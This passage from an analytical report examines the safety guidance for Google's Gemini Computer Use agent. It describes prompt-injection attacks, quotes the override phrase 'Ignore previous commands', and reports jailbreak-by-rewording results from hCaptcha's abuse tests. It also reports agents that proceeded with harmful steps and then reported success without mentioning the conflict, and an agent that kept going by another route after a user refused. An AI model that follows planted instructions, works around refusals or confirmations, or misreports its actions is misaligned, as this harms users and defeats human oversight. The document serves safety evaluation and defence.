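Google added a check to address the gap that sanitization leaves. Tech Dev Notes lists it among the changes of 24 June 2026. When the developer sets `enable_prompt_injection_detection` to true, Google examines the screenshots that the client code sends and blocks execution if it finds hidden hostile instructions, such as "Ignore previous commands". In the October documentation, Google offers the check for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and later models, so it was never available for the 2.5 model.

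The check looks for hidden commands, so it may miss an ordinary scam such as the free-Pixel survey. It also applies only to screenshots. Nothing in the documentation indicates that it covers the text of an email returned by a function the developer adds.

Google leaves the check off by default and gives no reason. It may have wanted to avoid slower responses or false alarms, since a wrongly blocked page could stop a legitimate task. The default is still a poor choice for a browser agent, because developers who have never heard of prompt injection are the least likely to turn the check on, and their agents may have few other defenses. Google's confirmation policies, by contrast, are on by default.

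The October examples are inconsistent. The main agent loop turns the check on in every request, which matters because each new page arrives in a new screenshot. The minimal example at the top of the page and the example with the safety system instruction both leave it off, so a developer who starts from either has to add the setting.

The documentation also doesn't specify how a block from this check reaches the client code. Developers should test that case before they rely on the check, and make sure their program stops when a block occurs.

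## How was the guidance received, and do its safeguards work?

Few people outside Google have assessed the safety guidance itself. Most reporters repeated Google's description of the safeguards, and developers mainly wrote about them when something broke. Outside tests give reason to doubt that the model refuses harmful requests or resists hostile web pages. But in the most relevant tests, the testers either didn't report how they set up the safeguards or tested a closely related model instead.

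### Press and expert reception

At launch, The Decoder's *New Google model to autonomously control browsers and mobile apps* listed the three risks Google identified and its controls for developers without assessing them. InfoQ's *Google DeepMind Launches Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model* also relayed Google's account, but quoted a critic, senior data science consultant Wissam Benhaddad. He thought such agents were not ready for production because they are extremely slow and ordinary API calls can often replace them, but he did not cite safety as a reason.

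Some coverage was misleading. SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model can navigate the web* (2025) said the model could buy things "without human supervision", but Google requires a person to approve every purchase.

Launch-day testers came across one safety question, which was whether the agent would solve CAPTCHAs. In VentureBeat's *Google's AI can now surf the web for you*, the reporter was "delighted" to watch it complete one on a demo site run by Browserbase. The software developer Simon Willison reported the same thing but then retracted it, explaining that Browserbase's own CAPTCHA solver had finished the test before Gemini had decided whether to do so (Willison, 2025). VentureBeat's reporter used the same site and probably saw the same solver at work.

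The retraction doesn't show that the model would have stopped and asked, and it points to a gap in the safeguards. In its launch post, Google DeepMind named bypassing CAPTCHAs as a potentially high-risk action, yet the company hosting the public demo was bypassing them automatically. Google's safety service checks the actions the model proposes, and the model hadn't proposed this one, so the service had nothing to flag.

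Later coverage was similar. Search Engine Journal's *Google Gemini can now control your computer* described the best practices in the 2026 documentation and connected them to a Google DeepMind scientist's warning about traps for agents, but did not examine how well the practices work.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 agents, is the nearest thing to an expert review of Google's documents. It lists only four agents with safety cards written specifically for them, including Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, though elsewhere it counts only two. It reports third-party testing for three agents, none of them Google's. Google therefore did better than most developers on disclosure, but the credit is for having a card, and Google's contains no safety figures. The survey relied on public documents and did not include tests of the agents.

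In *gemini-computer-use* (2026), the security company Snyk audited an add-on that lets other agents use Google's tool. Snyk rated the add-on a medium risk because it opens any web address and sends the model screenshots of the page. Any browser agent that visits public sites has this weakness, so the rating is weak evidence about Google's advice in particular.

### Developers' bug reports

The most revealing complaint is about confirmation. In *ComputerUseToolset*, issue 97 in Google's GitHub repository for the preview, the developer anant-acog described a failure in the Agent Development Kit, Google's toolkit for building agents. The developer was using Google's sample project without a custom agent loop, so the toolkit was responsible for handling confirmation.

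The task was harmless. The model had to open the pipeline page on a drug company's website and collect information. At one point it proposed a click, and the safety service required confirmation. The report does not mention what the click was for, though it may have been on a cookie banner. The toolkit displayed a dialog and the developer clicked "Yes", but the toolkit apparently failed to pass on the answer. The API rejected the next request with an error stating that the response had to acknowledge the safety decision.

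This failure was safe because the agent stopped. The error is also evidence that one safeguard works, because the API refused to continue without an acknowledgement. But a bug like this encourages bad workarounds, and the quickest is to set the acknowledgement field to true in every response, which would remove the protection for payments along with the false alarms.

A February 2026 copy of the issue shows no replies, assignee or linked fix. The toolkit's documentation was also slow to change. The August 2026 copy of Google's *Gemini API Computer Use tool for ADK* still used the 2.5 model in its example, although Google had shut that model down in July.

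Developers using OpenAI's tool met a similar error. In the forum thread *Computer tool has unacknowledged safety check*, a developer's code for controlling a Windows computer sometimes failed because it did not acknowledge OpenAI's safety checks. The omission was in the developer's own code, not in the company's toolkit. The developer asked how to make the model ignore the error and continue. A later warning in the same thread had the code "malicious_instructions", which at least identified the kind of danger OpenAI had detected.

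Code that uses OpenAI's tool has to return the particular checks it is acknowledging, whereas code that uses Google's only has to return "true". Neither company can tell whether a person saw the warning. The sample program in Steel's *Drive a browser with OpenAI Computer Use* acknowledges every check automatically by default, as does Steel's sample for Gemini. Steel warns against using that setting in production.

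Two more complaints concern controls that developers might rely on for safety. In *Exclusion of Tools Are Not Respected for Computer Use*, the developer sarinali reported that the 2.5 model and Gemini 3 Flash proposed actions excluded in the request. Developers can make their client code refuse those actions.

The other complaint is harder to work around. In the forum thread *Keep getting blockReason*, a developer automating devices on a local network reported that Google blocked requests involving one device's web page but allowed the same prompt on another type of device. The only reason Google gave was "OTHER". The developer saw no policy violation, and the reason was too vague to show whether the block was a false alarm.

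### Anthropic's and OpenAI's guidance

Google's guidance is strongest on confirmation and weakest on prompt injection. Anthropic's is nearly the reverse.

| | Google | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers confirmation | Google's safety service, or the model if the developer's system instruction tells it to ask | The developer's application | Safety checks in the API, and the developer's application |
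| Scanning for prompt injection | Off unless the developer turns it on | On by default; developers contact support to turn it off | An older model flagged malicious instructions; the current sample receives API safety checks without a setting to turn them on |
| What developers must do | The contract forbids automatically bypassing confirmation | The documentation tells developers to inform users of the risks and get their consent | An older guide requires developers to follow OpenAI's Usage Policy |

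The November 2026 copy of Anthropic's *Computer use tool* leaves the application to decide whether to ask a person for confirmation. Google gives developers more help, because its service can flag a payment that the developer forgot to plan for. But Anthropic's page includes a useful warning that the model can propose several actions in one response, so an application that asks for confirmation should do so before each action. Otherwise the agent could complete a whole transaction before anyone is asked.

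OpenAI combines the two approaches. Its November 2026 documentation tells developers to "ask for approval before making changes", and the API can also raise safety checks. Its first sample program stops when the API raises a check, and OpenAI advises adding a way to approve checks only if the application can handle them. This is a much safer starting point than Google's October sample, which approves flagged actions without waiting for an answer. OpenAI's sample also rechecks the button's position just before clicking, in case the page has changed since the approval.

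**Prompt injection.** Anthropic's classifiers scan screenshots automatically. When they detect a possible injection, they steer the model to check whether the instruction came from the user. Google's scan has a stronger response, blocking execution, but developers must turn it on. Anthropic also warns that its model sometimes follows commands on web pages even when they conflict with the user's instructions, and tells developers to keep the other precautions in place.

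Anthropic's instruction to get users' consent applies before the agent starts, while Google's ban on bypassing confirmation applies when the agent reaches a particular action, such as a payment. A copy of OpenAI's guide to its older model required developers to follow the Usage Policy and, much like Google's preview warning, discouraged high-stakes tasks. The documentation alone does not show whether Anthropic's and OpenAI's contracts also forbid bypassing confirmation.

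### Tests of harmful requests

hCaptcha's *Browser Agent Safety is an Afterthought for Vendors* (2025) reports the most direct outside test of the October 2025 tool. That month, hCaptcha asked five agents to commit 20 common kinds of abuse, including taking over accounts and testing card numbers. The testers began with a plain request, rephrased it if the agent refused, and then tried very basic tricks if necessary.

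"Gemini Computer Use" completed 14 of the 16 tasks that hCaptcha counted for it. It reset another user's password and made up missing card details. It also tried to hijack a login session and failed only because the tool lacked the means. The other agents did about as badly. Claude Computer Use and Manus AI completed all 18 of their tasks, ChatGPT Atlas 16 of 19, and Perplexity Comet 15 of 18.

hCaptcha concluded that Gemini was "limited only by capabilities", but its own table contradicts this. In five cases the testers needed a second attempt to overcome a refusal. The model therefore did have some resistance, though rewording the request was enough to defeat it.

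hCaptcha also does not describe how it accessed the model, whether the safety service required confirmation, or how the testers responded if it did. A tester playing a criminal would approve every request, so the results are evidence about the model's training and Google's blocking of prohibited actions, but not about whether confirmation protects an honest user.

Some of the tasks are ambiguous too. *Browser Agents Are Racing Ahead* (Wolffarth, 2025), an article by an hCaptcha manager, mentions agents that reset other people's passwords after the tester claimed to have permission. An agent can't check such a claim, and people do help relatives with their accounts. The agents should still have been more careful, but this is weaker evidence than an agent knowingly helping a thief. hCaptcha also sells bot-detection software, so it benefits if website owners worry about agents. Even so, the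 password resets and the session hijacking are hard to reconcile with a safety service that is supposed to stop prohibited actions.

### Tests of prompt injection

The best available figure for hostile web pages comes from tests of the model on which Google built the tool. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public contest in which people tried to redirect agents by planting instructions in the content the agents read. The organizers divided the number of successful attacks on each model by the number of chats contestants had with it.

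In the computer-use scenarios, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 16.2% of chats. The rate was 3.13% across all models and 1.1% for Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the most vulnerable model overall, and its rate for computer use was nearly double its 8.9% rate for other tools.

The contest undermines Google DeepMind's reliance on Gemini 2.5 Pro's safety evaluations, because that base model was unusually weak in the setting where Google planned to use the new one. However, the contest did not test Gemini 2.5 Computer Use itself, which had further training and a safety service around it. The rates also do not mean that one web page in six would hijack the agent, because the contestants were looking for attacks that worked.

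The Next Web's complaint that Google published no evidence for Gemini 3.5 Flash's defenses against prompt injection is fair, though Google DeepMind had described how it defended earlier Gemini models. In a May 2025 post, it described training Gemini on realistic attacks generated by an automated system. It also warned that defenses tested only against fixed attacks offer "a false sense of security", because attackers adapt. By that standard, Google should have tested 3.5 Flash against attackers who adapt to its defenses and published how often they succeeded.

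Anthropic has published this kind of result for its coding tool. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which Trajectory Labs, paid by Anthropic, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, some through a browser. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three newest Claude models with the tool's automatic safety check on. Attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a comparable check and 19.03% without it. The testers included no Google model and left out the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. Still, a developer choosing a model learns more from these figures than from a statement that Google used adversarial training.

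Attacks on finished products show that the problem persists. Notebookcheck reports that Zenity Labs demonstrated at the Black Hat security conference in 2026 that attackers could take over five AI browsers using ordinary content, such as an email or a calendar invitation. One was Gemini in Chrome, a consumer product separate from the developer tool. The others included products from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft.

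Harm that arises only from a combination of screens may be harder for a step-by-step check to catch. *SEAM* (2026) tests agents on tasks of this kind, in which every screen looks harmless by itself. The agents often went ahead with the harmful step during the task, even though they blocked it when asked directly about the same screens. In 81–87% of its harmful runs, one DeepSeek model stated the conflict in its reasoning, confirmed the action anyway, and then reported success without mentioning the problem.

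The researchers also replaced the safety limits with budget limits. The agents often failed to act on those too, and did slightly worse than with the safety limits. The main weakness therefore seems to be in carrying information from one screen to a later decision, whether or not the information concerns safety. The results are for other models, but they matter for Google's design because its safety service could approve every step of a harmful task if it judges each action without the earlier screens.

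### Do people read what they approve?

Even a safety service that flags every dangerous action protects users only if they read its approval requests. Studies of other agents suggest that people often don't. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this as "approval fatigue," in which people who have seen enough requests stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

In the largest experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding tasks. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

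Anthropic published these results to promote the automatic check. The testers were not risking their own files, so they may have been less careful than someone about to send their own money. But real users of the coding tool also approved 97% of its requests. Most of those requests were probably safe, so the high approval rate is weaker evidence of carelessness than it seems. The fall in attention over a session is more worrying.

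Smaller studies suggest the same. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants read permission requests carefully, while 13 used "Always Allow" just to make them go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports about agents and users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request did not explain what the command would do. Some cases involved both. The review *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that in commercial agents, the only alternative to constant requests is often an AI reviewer that users may have little or no control over.

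Google's tool has two advantages over the coding agents in these studies. It requires confirmation only for flagged actions, so users should see fewer requests, and each safety decision can include a plain-language explanation. A user is more likely to read one clear question about a $200 transfer than the fiftieth approval request of the day.

Google's sample system instruction reduces this advantage by adding more requests, up to three for a single bank transfer. A user who has just approved two harmless steps may approve the payment out of habit. Anthropic also found that users rejected 39% of the plans its agent proposed, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People may reject a plan for reasons other than safety, but the difference suggests that they pay more attention when asked about the whole task.

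Refusing a request may not stop the agent either. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee turned down several requests, but the agent continued by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limit. Google's May sample could have the same problem because its outer loop keeps running after a "no". The model could then look for another way to complete the task, which the user would also have to recognize and refuse.
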